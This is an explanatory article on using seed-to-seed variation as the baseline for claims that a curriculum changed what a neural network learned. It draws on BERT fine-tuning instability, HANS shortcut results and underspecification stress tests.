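# Run-to-run variation as the baseline for claims that data order changed what a neural network learned

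## What a claim that data order changed a mechanism has to show

Run-to-run variation is the difference between neural networks trained with the same code and data but different random seeds. A seed is a number that determines the random choices a training program makes. Two networks trained with different seeds often get nearly the same score on the usual test even though they have learned different things. This is a problem for research on curricula, which are deliberate orderings of the training data. If a researcher trains one network on ordered data and another on shuffled data and finds that they work differently inside, the researcher still needs to know how different two networks trained on shuffled data would have been.

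### Training, seeds and data order

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training starts from random weights, called the initialization. The program takes a small batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. It then finds the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, moves the weights a short step in the opposite direction, and goes on to the next batch. One step replaces θ with θ − η∇L_A(θ), where θ is the weights, L_A is the loss on batch A, and η is the step size. A run is one complete training of a network from a single seed, and its data order is the sequence in which it uses the examples.

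Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the order of the batches matters. *The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) traces this effect to the curvature of the loss. After a step on batch A, the gradient on batch B is approximately ∇L_B − ηH_B∇L_A, where η is the learning rate and H_B is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on B. The end points of the two possible orders therefore differ by approximately η²(H_B∇L_A − H_A∇L_B). This difference is tiny for one pair of batches, but a run takes thousands of steps over a loss surface with many valleys, and a small early displacement can determine which valley the run ends in. If the surface were a single bowl, the order would not affect the final solution. Because it has many valleys, the result of every ordinary run depends partly on its shuffle.

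The seed usually controls the initialization and the data order, though this varies between programs. Fine-tuning continues training from an already trained network, so often only a small set of new weights is initialized at random. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, for example, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek, and their seed set the starting values of some added weights and the order of the data. Image generators of the kind that *The FID Lottery* (2026) examines also draw fresh noise at every training step. Even repeating a seed does not guarantee an identical network, because processors working together may add numbers in a different order and round them differently.

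A curriculum is a data order set by a rule, such as easy examples first, instead of by a shuffle. *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) gives the formal definition. Let P(z) be the distribution of examples that the network should finally learn from. At stage λ, which runs from 0 to 1, each example z has a weight W_λ(z) between 0 and 1, and the program samples from Q_λ(z) ∝ W_λ(z)P(z). The sequence is a curriculum if the entropy of Q_λ (roughly, the diversity of the examples) keeps rising, no example's weight ever falls, and all the weights equal 1 at the end. *When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2020) uses a more practical recipe, which combines a scoring function that rates each example's difficulty, a pacing function that sets how much of the data the program can sample from at each step, and a choice of direction (easiest first, hardest first, or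 random).

Bengio and colleagues proposed that a curriculum speeds up training and can also change which minimum of the loss the network settles in. The second effect bears on mechanisms. In their best-known experiment, a small network learned to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart after first training only on easier shapes (squares, circles and equilateral triangles). They trained 20 seeds for each length of that first phase and plotted the distribution of test errors. The best results came when the easier shapes took up half of the 256 passes allowed through the data. Comparing distributions is therefore as old as the formal definition of a curriculum, although they compared test errors rather than mechanisms.

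### Scores and mechanisms

A score summarizes a network's answers, while a mechanism is the internal computation that produces them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes behavioural study, which looks only at pairs of inputs and outputs on a finite test set, from mechanistic study, which examines the weights and the activations (the intermediate values the network computes on the way to an answer). Researchers often describe a mechanism as a circuit, a subgraph of the network's computation whose parts jointly produce some behaviour. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), the components that matter are the ones that cause the behaviour, and researchers can identify them by interfering with components and observing what changes.

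Networks that give the same answers on a task can use different mechanisms to compute them. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock face. With the training set fixed, small changes to the initialization or the training settings produced qualitatively different algorithms. However, whether two algorithms count as different depends on the level of detail at which they are described. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) presents both of the main types as versions of a single, more abstract procedure. A claim about mechanism therefore needs to specify a measure, M, which can be any number that is computed from a trained network and tracks the mechanism in question, such as the loss of accuracy after switching off a particular component.

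M can also be a score on a well-chosen test. In-distribution examples are new examples from the same source as the training data; out-of-distribution examples come from a different source. A network that relies on a shortcut and one that has learned the intended rule may perform equally well in distribution, but an out-of-distribution test can include cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, used such a test on a hundred fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT. All of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% in distribution, but their scores on sentences with subject and object swapped ranged from 0% to 66%. This evidence is indirect because, although two networks that answer the same question differently must differ somewhere in their computations, the test alone does not show where, and two networks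 that pass it may do so in different ways.

How much results vary across seeds also depends a lot on the measure M. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration from three seeds, accuracy varied by 7.7 points, more than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured. The share of answers that missed the requested format ranged from 3% to 41%, while the typical length of the written reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. The spread in accuracy therefore can't be used to estimate the spread in a circuit measure, or the reverse.

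### Two candidate causes

Suppose that M differs between one curriculum run and one shuffled run. M would also have differed between two shuffled runs, because each would have its own random data order and random initialization. Even ten examples have 3,628,800 possible orders, and a shuffle picks one of them. The difference in M could therefore come from the ordering rule or from chance.

The distribution of M over many shuffled runs, the random-order baseline, can separate the effect of data order from chance. Closer study of the two networks cannot, because even if a researcher maps both circuits completely and confirms that they differ, chance remains as good an explanation as before. Without the baseline, a researcher compares an intervention with zero and assumes that the noise is zero, as Kirouane and Petrocheilos say they used to do.

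Limited budgets push researchers towards comparing one run per condition. In *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis*, Vijayakumar, Timofte and Ignatov (2026) fine-tuned a code-writing model on examples in order of increasing variety and had the budget for only one training run per condition. They call their findings single-run observations, which is the right description for the findings of any paper with the same design, whether or not it includes that warning.

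The null hypothesis puts the point in symbols. Write I for the initialization, Π for the data order and M(I, Π) for the measure on the network that results. Under random order, every Π is equally likely. Under the curriculum, Π comes only from the orders that the rule allows, often more than one, since many rules leave the order within a stage to chance. The null says that for every value m,

Pr[M(I, Π) ≤ m | curriculum] = Pr[M(I, Π) ≤ m | random order].

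The null hypothesis predicts that M will have the same distribution across curriculum runs as across shuffled runs, not that a curriculum run and a shuffled run will agree. It can therefore fail even when the average doesn't change. A curriculum that left the mean of M alone but made M vary much less from run to run would still have had a real effect on training.

### "Order matters" and "this ordering rule matters"

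The claim that order matters is easily confused with the claim that a particular ordering rule matters. Order matters if, for some initialization i, two orders π and π′ lead to different networks, so that M(i, π) ≠ M(i, π′). An ordering rule matters if the null is false, meaning that orders that follow the rule lead to different networks than shuffles do.

Shuffled runs are enough to prove the first claim. The experiment holds the initialization fixed, changes only the shuffle, and checks whether M moves by more than hardware rounding can explain. *The FID Lottery* reports such an experiment on an image generator. With only the data order varying, the quality score spread about half as widely as when every random source varied. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) also used no ordering rule, and found that whether a run turned out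 well depended on the combination of its initialization and data order.

This kind of result makes it harder to support the second claim, that a particular curriculum had an effect. If shuffling alone leads networks to different solutions, a curriculum may produce an unusual solution merely because it changes the order of the data. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) cites curriculum experiments as evidence that learning is sensitive to the order of presentation. A curriculum effect that exceeds run-to-run variation does establish that sensitivity, but we can't infer a curriculum effect from sensitivity to order alone.

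In his main experiment, LeDoux trained networks on the same modular arithmetic examples and changed only their order. A rule-based order, repeated on every pass through the data, reached 99.5% accuracy on unseen problems, while ordinary random shuffling reached 0.30% after 5,000 passes. A random order that he fixed once and then repeated also reached 99.5%, so it seems that most of the improvement came from repeating an order and that this particular rule was not necessary. The result comes from a single-author preprint, so I would not rely on the size of the effect, but it shows why random-order runs should repeat their order if the curriculum does.

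### A worked example

Suppose a curriculum run scores 60 on a test of mechanism and a shuffled run scores 40. The researcher then does five more shuffled runs. The table shows two possible outcomes.

| | All six shuffled runs | Mean | Standard deviation | Curriculum run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow spread | 38, 39, 40, 41, 42, 43 | 40.5 | 1.9 | 60 |
| Wide spread | 15, 28, 40, 47, 62, 70 | 43.7 | 20.6 | 60 |

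With the narrow spread, the curriculum run lies more than ten standard deviations above the shuffled mean, so luck is a poor explanation. But there is only one curriculum run, and by rank alone it would come first of the seven runs one time in seven under the null, which is one reason significance tests need more runs. With the wide spread, two of the six shuffled runs beat the curriculum run, whose result of 60 is less than one standard deviation above the mean. The original gap of 20 points is the same in both rows, but in the second it is next to no evidence about the rule, which may have no effect or a moderate one that can't be detected with seven runs.

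*Statistical Properties of the King Wen Sequence* (2026) describes two training variants that had seemed to lower a small language model's prediction error by 0.023 and 0.021 bits per byte of text. Thirty runs of the unmodified setup, differing only in seed, then covered a range of 0.041, and both gains fell within it. *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026) compares a curriculum of six simulated environments with 30 random sequences of the same length. The curriculum succeeded every time, well above the average for the random sequences, which was 10% under a short training budget and 63% under a long one. However, this difference in success doesn't yet show a difference in mechanism, and it may owe little to order. Sorting the random sequences by complexity raised their short-budget success only from 10% to 13%, which suggests that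 the choice of environments mattered more than their order.

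## Fine-tuning runs that fail and fine-tuning runs that learn something else

A measure M can vary from seed to seed in fine-tuning for two reasons. Some runs never learn the task and score about as well as a trivial guess. Others learn it equally well but treat unfamiliar examples differently from one another. An ordering that only makes training fail less often hasn't changed what a successfully trained network learns, so researchers have to separate these two sources of variation to support a claim about mechanism.

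Most of the detailed evidence concerns BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT was small enough for researchers to fine-tune it dozens or hundreds of times, which is rarely affordable with its successors.

### Runs that never learn the task

The larger, 24-layer version of BERT had a reputation for failing on small datasets. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, measured how often this happened by fine-tuning it from 50 seeds on each of four small datasets. The seed determined only the starting weights of the new output layer and the order of the examples. One dataset, RTE, has about 2,500 pairs of sentences, and the model has to decide whether the first sentence in each pair implies the second. With the optimizer then standard for BERT, 48% of the RTE runs ended below 55% accuracy, which is close to chance.

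Counting failures requires a cut-off. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2020) follows Dodge and colleagues in counting a run as failed if its final accuracy is no higher than that of a majority classifier, which always gives the most common answer. On RTE this means 53% or less. A run that ended at 54% would be a success under this rule but would fall among the near-chance runs in the other paper.

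Researchers had two common explanations for the failures, and Mosbach and colleagues tested both. The first was catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. Failed runs did get worse at BERT's original task, predicting hidden words. But most of the damage was in the upper layers, and restoring the original weights in about 10 of the 24 layers often repaired it. The failed runs also hadn't learned the new task. Their training loss stayed near ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the loss of a model that assigns probability one half to each of two possible answers. Forgetting normally happens because a network has learned something new, so here it looks like a symptom of the failure rather than its cause.

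Mosbach and colleagues found that small datasets, the other proposed explanation for failed runs, make training unstable mainly because they mean fewer training steps. They drew 1,000 examples from each of three larger datasets and fine-tuned BERT on each sample with 25 seeds. With the usual three passes through the data, many more runs failed than on the full datasets. When they trained on the same 1,000 examples for as many steps as the full dataset would have taken, only one run failed across all three datasets. Accuracy was still lower than on the full datasets because the model had fewer examples to learn from, but it varied across seeds almost as little.

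In a failed run, the gradients vanish. In the failed RTE run that Mosbach and colleagues plotted, only the top layers received sizable gradients, and by the end of training the gradients were nearly a hundred times smaller than in a successful run, so the lower layers hardly changed. The failed network ended up in a region of high loss, separated by a barrier of even higher loss from the region that the successful run reached.

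Both papers trace much of the problem to a correction missing from the optimizer. BERT's training code used a version of Adam, a method that keeps a running average m of the gradients and a running average v of their squares, and moves each weight by −ηm/√v. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small during the first steps. The full method corrects for this, which amounts to multiplying the step size η at step t by

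√(1 − β₂ᵗ) / (1 − β₁ᵗ),

where β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages change and usually equal 0.9 and 0.999. The factor is 0.32 at the first step, 0.15 at the tenth and 0.31 at the hundredth. Leaving it out makes the early steps three to six times larger than Adam's designers intended.

The original BERT code left out Adam's bias correction, and several widely used libraries copied the omission. This does little harm on a large dataset, because the correction factor is close to 1 for most of the training. But a three-pass run on RTE lasts fewer than 500 steps at the batch size that Mosbach and colleagues used, and even its last step is about 1.6 times as large as it should be.

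### How far the remedies shrank the spread

Mosbach and colleagues restored the correction and trained for 20 passes instead of 3. The table compares their recipe with the original over 25 seeds. RTE is scored by accuracy. MRPC, the task of judging whether two sentences are paraphrases, is scored by F1, which combines precision and recall. CoLA, the task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical, is scored by a correlation, and a trivial guess scores 0.

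| Dataset | Original recipe: mean (standard deviation) | Original recipe: best run | New recipe: mean (standard deviation) | New recipe: best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 50.9 (4.5) | 67.5 | 67.3 (2.7) | 71.1 |
| MRPC | 84.0 (3.9) | 91.2 | 90.3 (0.8) | 91.7 |
| CoLA | 45.6 (25.6) | 64.6 | 62.1 (1.8) | 65.3 |

On CoLA the standard deviation fell by a factor of 14 and the mean rose by 16.5 points, but the best run improved by less than a point. We would expect this if the new recipe mostly prevented failures. If a quarter of the original runs failed and scored 0, while the rest scored about 62, the mean would be 46.5 and the standard deviation about 27, close to the figures in the table. The original standard deviation of 25.6 could therefore come from two tight clusters of scores rather than a broad band of mediocre ones.

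RTE shows the opposite danger, that a narrow spread can result from failed runs. The original recipe's standard deviation of 4.5 looks moderate, but the mean was below the majority classifier's 53%, so the runs were close together partly because so many of them had failed. Mosbach and colleagues mention settings in which the spread was small because every run ended below 53%.

Zhang and colleagues kept the corrected optimizer and tested two further remedies over 20 seeds. They trained for longer, and they replaced the pretrained weights in the top few layers with random values, on the theory that those layers had become too specialized in predicting hidden words. On RTE, the corrected optimizer alone gave a mean of 69.5 with a standard deviation of 2.5. Resetting the top layers gave 72.6 and 1.6, longer training gave 72.3 and 1.9, and the two together gave 73.1 and 1.3. On CoLA, where the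 corrected optimizer already gave a standard deviation of 1.5, neither remedy reduced it.

So the failures can be fixed, but a spread of a point or two remains, and better optimization doesn't obviously remove it. Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned 450 BERT models on RTE with different seeds and settings. Models with nearly the same training loss still differed noticeably in accuracy on new examples, even when that loss was close to zero.

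Zhang and colleagues also used the corrected optimizer to retest several methods that other researchers had proposed for stabilizing fine-tuning, and most of the benefits shrank. Mosbach and colleagues had found that Mixout, which randomly resets some weights to their pretrained values during training, scored 3.8 points higher on MRPC than the original recipe. With the corrected optimizer, Zhang and colleagues found it 0.4 points worse than ordinary fine-tuning. The two papers used different test examples, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but Mixout had probably been compensating for the faulty optimizer. A curriculum tested only with that optimizer could have seemed to help for the same reason.

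### A hundred runs that all learned the task

The hundred BERT runs of McCoy and colleagues show the variation that remains when no run fails. They fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT, for which Mosbach and colleagues saw no instability, on a large training set, MNLI. The task was natural language inference, in which the model predicts whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Every run started from the same pretrained weights. Only the initial weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples varied.

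The hundred runs performed similarly on new MNLI examples. Their scores were within about a point of one another, and two runs chosen at random gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. All hundred runs were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples and all hundred were wrong on another 526, so the seed made no difference to whether the answer was correct on 72% of the examples.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the runs on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that some of them had designed to expose three shortcuts. A model that uses the lexical overlap shortcut assumes that a premise implies any hypothesis made up of words from the premise. A model that uses the subsequence shortcut assumes that a premise implies any unbroken string of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would imply "The actor danced". The constituent shortcut is similar but applies to complete grammatical units, so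 "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept". These shortcuts often give the right answer on ordinary text, so training on MNLI does little to discourage them.

For each shortcut, HANS contains some pairs where it gives the right answer and others where it gives the wrong one. One of the simplest tests swaps subject and object:

- Premise: The doctor visited the lawyer.
- Hypothesis: The lawyer visited the doctor.

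The premise doesn't imply the hypothesis, although the two sentences contain exactly the same words. A model that relies on word overlap will predict that it does, and will score 0% on pairs of this kind. A model that guessed at random between "implies" and "doesn't imply" would score about 50%. A score far below 50% therefore means that the model is consistently applying a rule that is wrong for these sentences.

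A model could also score low on the swapped sentences by always answering "implies", or high by never answering it. On the other half of HANS, where word overlap gives the right answer, every run scored between 93% and 98%, so no run scored well on the swapped sentences by rejecting everything. Every run also did well on MNLI, where all three answers occur, so none was giving the same answer every time.

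The next table gives the results for the five kinds of sentence where word overlap misleads.

| Construction | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 |
| Conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |

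The safer conclusion is that the runs differed in how far they relied on word overlap. Even the best runs were only modestly above chance, which is too weak a result to show that some runs had learned English syntax and others hadn't.

The same hundred networks that varied widely on the swap sentences barely differed on the passive ones. Nearly all of them predicted that "The student was stopped by the doctor" implies "The student stopped the doctor", and the standard deviation was only one point. A passive score of 20% after training with a curriculum would therefore be far outside anything the shuffles produced, but a swap score of 40% would be unremarkable.

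McCoy and colleagues suggest that the differences arise because the loss surface has many minima, but this is a conjecture, since they didn't examine the surface. Their result is an example of underspecification, in which a training procedure can produce many networks that perform equally well in distribution but behave differently on other data.

### Whether the test exaggerates the spread

HANS consists of sentences built from templates, so it contains many near-copies of the same problem. One could object that the spread is large only because of this: if a run changes its answer to one sentence, it will probably change its answers to hundreds of others. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, worked out how much this matters. Let Cᵢ be 1 if a run gets example i right and 0 if not, and let N be the number of examples. Over seeds,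 the variance of accuracy is

Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σᵢ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σᵢ<ⱼ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ).

The first term is the variance that would remain if every example flipped independently. The second measures how much examples flip together. For BERT on MNLI, the total standard deviation was 0.24 points, and the independent part alone would have given 0.18. On HANS, the total was 1.51 points and the independent part 0.10, so almost all of the variation came from groups of examples changing together.

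This means a test's size can be misleading, since thousands of template sentences may carry no more information about a run than a few dozen varied ones. The differences between runs can still be real. If a single rule inside the network determines the answers to a group of sentences, those answers should flip together when the rule changes. For someone studying mechanisms, correlated flips are a clue about where to look, although they don't identify the computation responsible.

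Zhou, Nie and colleagues also showed that the pattern extends beyond HANS and BERT. They trained eight models from ten seeds each and tested them on 15 inference datasets. Every model's scores were stable on the standard test sets and on some special-purpose sets, including a hard subset of ordinary examples. Scores on sets built from synthetic rules, such as those about numbers, were often very unstable. In the most extreme case, scores for the large version of RoBERTa (a successor to BERT) had a standard deviation 27 times as large on a numerical test as on MNLI, after adjusting for dataset size.

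Averages over a whole test can hide much of this variation. The overall HANS scores of their ten runs spanned only about 4 points, because the total includes many constructions on which all runs agree. McCoy and colleagues found the much wider ranges by separating the constructions and training ten times as many runs. Accuracy on the numerical test also jumped during training, sometimes sharply from one saved copy of the model to the next. Some of the difference between two seeds may therefore come from when training happened to stop, so a comparison also has to fix the stopping point in advance.

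Choosing better checkpoints doesn't eliminate the variation between runs. Zhou, Nie and colleagues set aside part of each special-purpose test and used it to pick the best checkpoint from each run. This raised the average score on several tests, but the standard deviation on HANS only fell from 1.57 to 1.51, and on some other tests it rose.

### The same pattern in small networks

Studies of much smaller networks had already found runs that score about the same on the standard test but differ on other tests. Weber, Shekhar and Balasubramanian (2018), in *The Fine Line between Linguistic Generalization and Failure in Seq2Seq-Attention Models*, trained 50 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, on a simple rewriting task. The network had to replace each input symbol with three output symbols from a set used only for that input symbol. Each training input had five to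 ten symbols, all different. All 50 runs scored above 99.7% on new inputs of this kind.

The researchers then tried sequences with repeated symbols, shorter sequences and longer ones. These would be no harder for anyone who understood the task.

| Seed | Standard test | Repeated symbols | Short sequences | Long sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5740 | 99.9% | 45.7% | 56.6% | 97.6% |
| 10000 | 99.9% | 98.6% | 32.8% | 0.2% |
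| 30468 | 99.9% | 86.4% | 96.4% | 12.9% |

Of the 50 networks, the one trained with seed 5740 was the best on long sequences and the worst on repeated symbols. Across the runs, scores on these two tests had a correlation of −0.71, so a network that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. A single measure of generalization would have ranked the networks without showing that they had different weaknesses.

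Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018), in *Memorize or generalize?*, searched for a rarer outcome. Their networks memorized eight lookup tables, each turning a string of three bits into another, and then practised applying two tables in succession. The researchers tested them on combinations of tables and inputs they had held back, which a network would get right if it had learned to chain the tables but not if it had memorized each pair separately. The paper reports 50,000 runs, although McCoy and colleagues give the number as 5,000.

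Most runs learned their training examples, but only about 2% scored above 80% on the held-out ones, and 0.75% scored above 90%. No network trained on scrambled table names came close to these scores, so the successes weren't an artifact of the tables. Liška and colleagues attribute them to chance factors such as task order, not to initialization.

If 2% of shuffled runs produce such a network, a researcher with ten shuffled runs has an 82% chance of seeing none. If the one curriculum run then produced one by chance, it would look like a result that shuffled training never produces.

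### Newer and larger models

Failures haven't disappeared from recent work. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned the large version of RoBERTa from five seeds on 13 language tasks. On a large dataset of paired questions, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.07 points. On one version of RTE it was 18.2, around a mean of 69.6%. (The paper calls these figures variances, but its formula gives standard deviations.)

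Zhou, Savova and Wang don't separate failed runs from successful ones. But two failed runs near 50% and three successful ones near 85% would have a mean of 71% and a standard deviation of 17, so failures probably account for most of the spread on that task. Failures may also explain the spread on two of the other tasks, which have standard deviations above 12. These figures therefore aren't evidence that RoBERTa found many different solutions.

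The paper's comparison of individual answers is more informative about runs that succeeded. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the standard deviation was only 0.24 points, but two runs still disagreed on about 5% of the questions on average. The paper's more striking example, a paraphrase task with stable accuracy and little agreement, is unreliable. The paper reports that mean accuracy was 90% and that two runs were both right on only 52% of the examples, but two runs that are each right 90% of the time must both be right on at least 80%.

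RoBERTa dates from 2019, so a 2025 study of it doesn't show how present-day language models behave. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's Greek reasoning experiment used a model closer to present-day ones, with about 36 billion parameters, of which about 4 billion were used for any one word. The three runs behind their 7.7-point range averaged 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. Two scores were nearly equal and the third was much lower, which looks more like an occasional bad run than even scatter.

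Most of the low run's shortfall was on logic problems, where it scored 35.6% and the others scored 56.2% and 54.0%. The logic score averages the share of correct answers over three classes (true, false and unknown), so a model that always gave the same answer would get 33%. In one of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's configurations, changing the seed cut the share of true statements that the model recognized from 84.7% to 17.3% but did not affect the other two classes. The model answered "unknown" where it had answered "true" with the other seed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos interpret this as a shift in the model's default answer rather than a loss of reasoning ability. If they are right, the low run neither simply failed nor learned a new way to solve the problems.

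Three runs of one configuration, in a preprint from the company that trained the models, can't establish how common such mishaps are. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points for the standard deviation. The runs do show that a large pretrained model and modern fine-tuning methods don't guarantee repeatable results, but they don't provide a modern equivalent of the HANS result, in which runs with matching scores relied on different shortcuts.

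*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) applies the same kind of control to behaviour instead of accuracy. It fine-tunes language models on their original instruction data with three seeds, then measures how much their cognitive-bias scores vary and whether each bias points in the same direction in most of the runs. The paper notes that comparisons across seeds are rare for large models because each run is so expensive. The hundred BERT runs remain such an important reference mainly because of that cost, not because of any evidence that the spread has gone away.

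### Counting failures in a curriculum comparison

Suppose that a fraction p of runs fail, that M averages μ_F over the failed runs, and that it averages μ_S over the successful ones. The mean over all runs is then

pμ_F + (1 − p)μ_S.

If a curriculum lowers the failure rate from p_random to p_curriculum and changes nothing else, the mean of M moves by (p_random − p_curriculum)(μ_S − μ_F). On CoLA, eliminating a failure rate of one quarter, with successful runs at 62 and failed ones at 0, would raise the mean by 15.5 points, and the actual rise was 16.5. Mosbach and colleagues used a better optimizer and more steps, but a data order that got every run through its difficult early phase would produce the same rise.

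That would be a real and useful effect of the curriculum, and a significance test on all the runs could correctly reject the null hypothesis. But the researcher could still be wrong to conclude that the curriculum had led the network to a different mechanism, because the successful runs might be computing exactly what they would have computed if the data had been shuffled.

Failed runs can also push M in unexpected directions. HANS treats "contradicts" and "neither" as a single answer, "doesn't imply". A failed run that answered "neither" to everything would score 100% on the swapped sentences, higher than any of the hundred runs that McCoy and colleagues trained. A failed run that always answered "implies" would score 0% and look like an extreme case of the word-overlap shortcut. Neither score would reflect anything the network had learned about word order.

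The remedy is to count failures separately and compare M among the runs that learned the task. A researcher has to choose the rule for failure before seeing the results, because otherwise it is too easy to discard runs that don't fit the pattern. The majority-classifier rule is a good starting point, since it depends only on the training task. A rule that depended on M could exclude the variation the researcher is trying to measure. McCoy and colleagues, for example, would have lost much of their main finding if they had excluded every run that scored near 0% on the swapped sentences.

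Some runs will be hard to classify under any rule. The low run of Kirouane and Petrocheilos succeeds by its overall average, but its logic score is barely above what it would get by always giving the same answer. A study of how such a model does logic would need to classify runs by their performance on the logic problems specifically.

Leaving out failed runs can itself bias the comparison. Suppose some initializations fail under most shuffles but succeed under the curriculum. The successful curriculum runs will then include networks from initializations that are mostly missing from the successful shuffled runs. M could differ between the two groups for that reason alone, even if the curriculum had no effect on runs that would have succeeded anyway. The problem gets worse as the difference in failure rates grows.

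It is therefore better to fix the training recipe first, with a properly corrected optimizer and enough steps, until hardly any runs fail in either condition. The retest by Zhang and colleagues suggests that some apparent benefits will disappear at this stage. If failures persist, the paper should report how many runs failed, out of how many, for the curriculum and for the shuffles, and the distribution of M among the successful runs in each.

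## How large the spread is in pretraining, and whether it is only noise

McCoy and colleagues started all hundred of their runs from the same pretrained weights, so the differences between the runs arose in fine-tuning. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, has its own random seed. Because repeating pretraining is expensive, many researchers drew conclusions about BERT from the single copy that Google had released. The few groups that have repeated it find that pretraining runs also differ from one another. But some of that difference comes from the test rather than the networks, and the test can account for nearly all of the difference in ordinary accuracy.

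### Many networks with the same score

The usual name for the problem comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training pipeline (the code, data and settings together) picks a predictor f from some class of functions by trying to make its expected loss on the training distribution P small:

R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)].

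A training pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different predictors whose loss is close to the best achievable. These predictors score about the same on the ordinary test, so details such as the seed determine which one the pipeline returns.

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a textbook epidemic model that has two parameters, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D a person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. If the rate is 0.2 per day, β = 0.3 with D = 10 fits the data, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak under the first pair, and less than 5% under the second. When they fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the initial value of D.

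If a pipeline is underspecified, some seeds learn a shortcut and others don't. This differs from the more familiar problem of training data that reward the wrong rule. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks helped predict the diagnosis in the training data, so we would expect every seed to learn to use them.

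The HANS results probably include examples of both. Nearly every run failed on the passive sentences, which suggests that something common to all the runs favoured the wrong rule. Scores on the swapped sentences varied widely between runs, which is the pattern expected from underspecification.

### Stress tests on runs that differ only in seed

D'Amour and colleagues detect underspecification with stress tests, which measure behaviour that the ordinary test doesn't. Some compare accuracy between subgroups, such as patients with different skin types. Others change the whole test distribution, for instance by blurring every image. A contrastive test changes one detail of an input, such as a pronoun, and checks whether the output changes in a way it shouldn't.

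The method is to train the same pipeline several times, usually changing only the seed, and confirm that the networks score nearly the same on the ordinary test. Researchers then run the stress tests to see how much the results vary, whether the ordinary score predicts that variation, and whether it reflects systematic differences between the networks. A few dozen seeds can't explore all of F*, so the method is more likely to miss underspecification than to exaggerate it.

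The main vision experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on ImageNet photographs. Four of the stress tests below use the ordinary test images, corrupted at the highest intensity. ObjectNet contains new photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation over 50 seeds (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet images | 75.9% | 0.1 |
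| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 |

The spread on pixelated images was more than 20 times the spread on ordinary images, but the spread on ObjectNet was only about twice as large, so a change of distribution doesn't always produce a wide spread. A network's accuracy on ordinary images was little help in predicting its accuracy on corrupted ones, and the confidence intervals for all the correlations between the two included zero.

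For their language experiments, they pretrained the large version of BERT from five seeds and fine-tuned each model from 20 seeds, making 100 networks for each task. On one task, deciding which of two people or things a pronoun refers to, all 100 networks scored between 96.0% and 96.5%.

The stress test used sentences in which a pronoun could refer to a person named by profession, such as a doctor, or to someone else. The grammar and meaning of each sentence determine which person it refers to, so the pronoun's gender should make no difference. D'Amour and colleagues measured how much the pronoun's gender changed the prediction for each profession, and correlated this with the share of women in that profession in the United States. A network that ignored gender would have a correlation near zero. The correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, about as wide a range as earlier researchers had found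 across different types of model (0.31 to 0.55).

Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model tended to have similar correlations. The paper summarizes this with an F statistic, which compares the variance between pretraining seeds with the variance within them. With 20 fine-tuning runs per pretrained model, F should be roughly 1 + 20r, where r is the variance due to the pretraining seed divided by the variance due to the fine-tuning seed. Pretraining then accounts for r/(1 + r) of the total variance.

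| Measure | F | Approximate share from the pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on MNLI (matched test set) | 1.7 | 3% |
| Accuracy on HANS | 5.0 | 16% |
| Gender correlation in the pronoun task | 7.9 | 26% |
| Accuracy on MNLI with an irrelevant negation added (matched) | 19.6 | 48% |
| Accuracy in the pronoun task | 49.0 | 71% |

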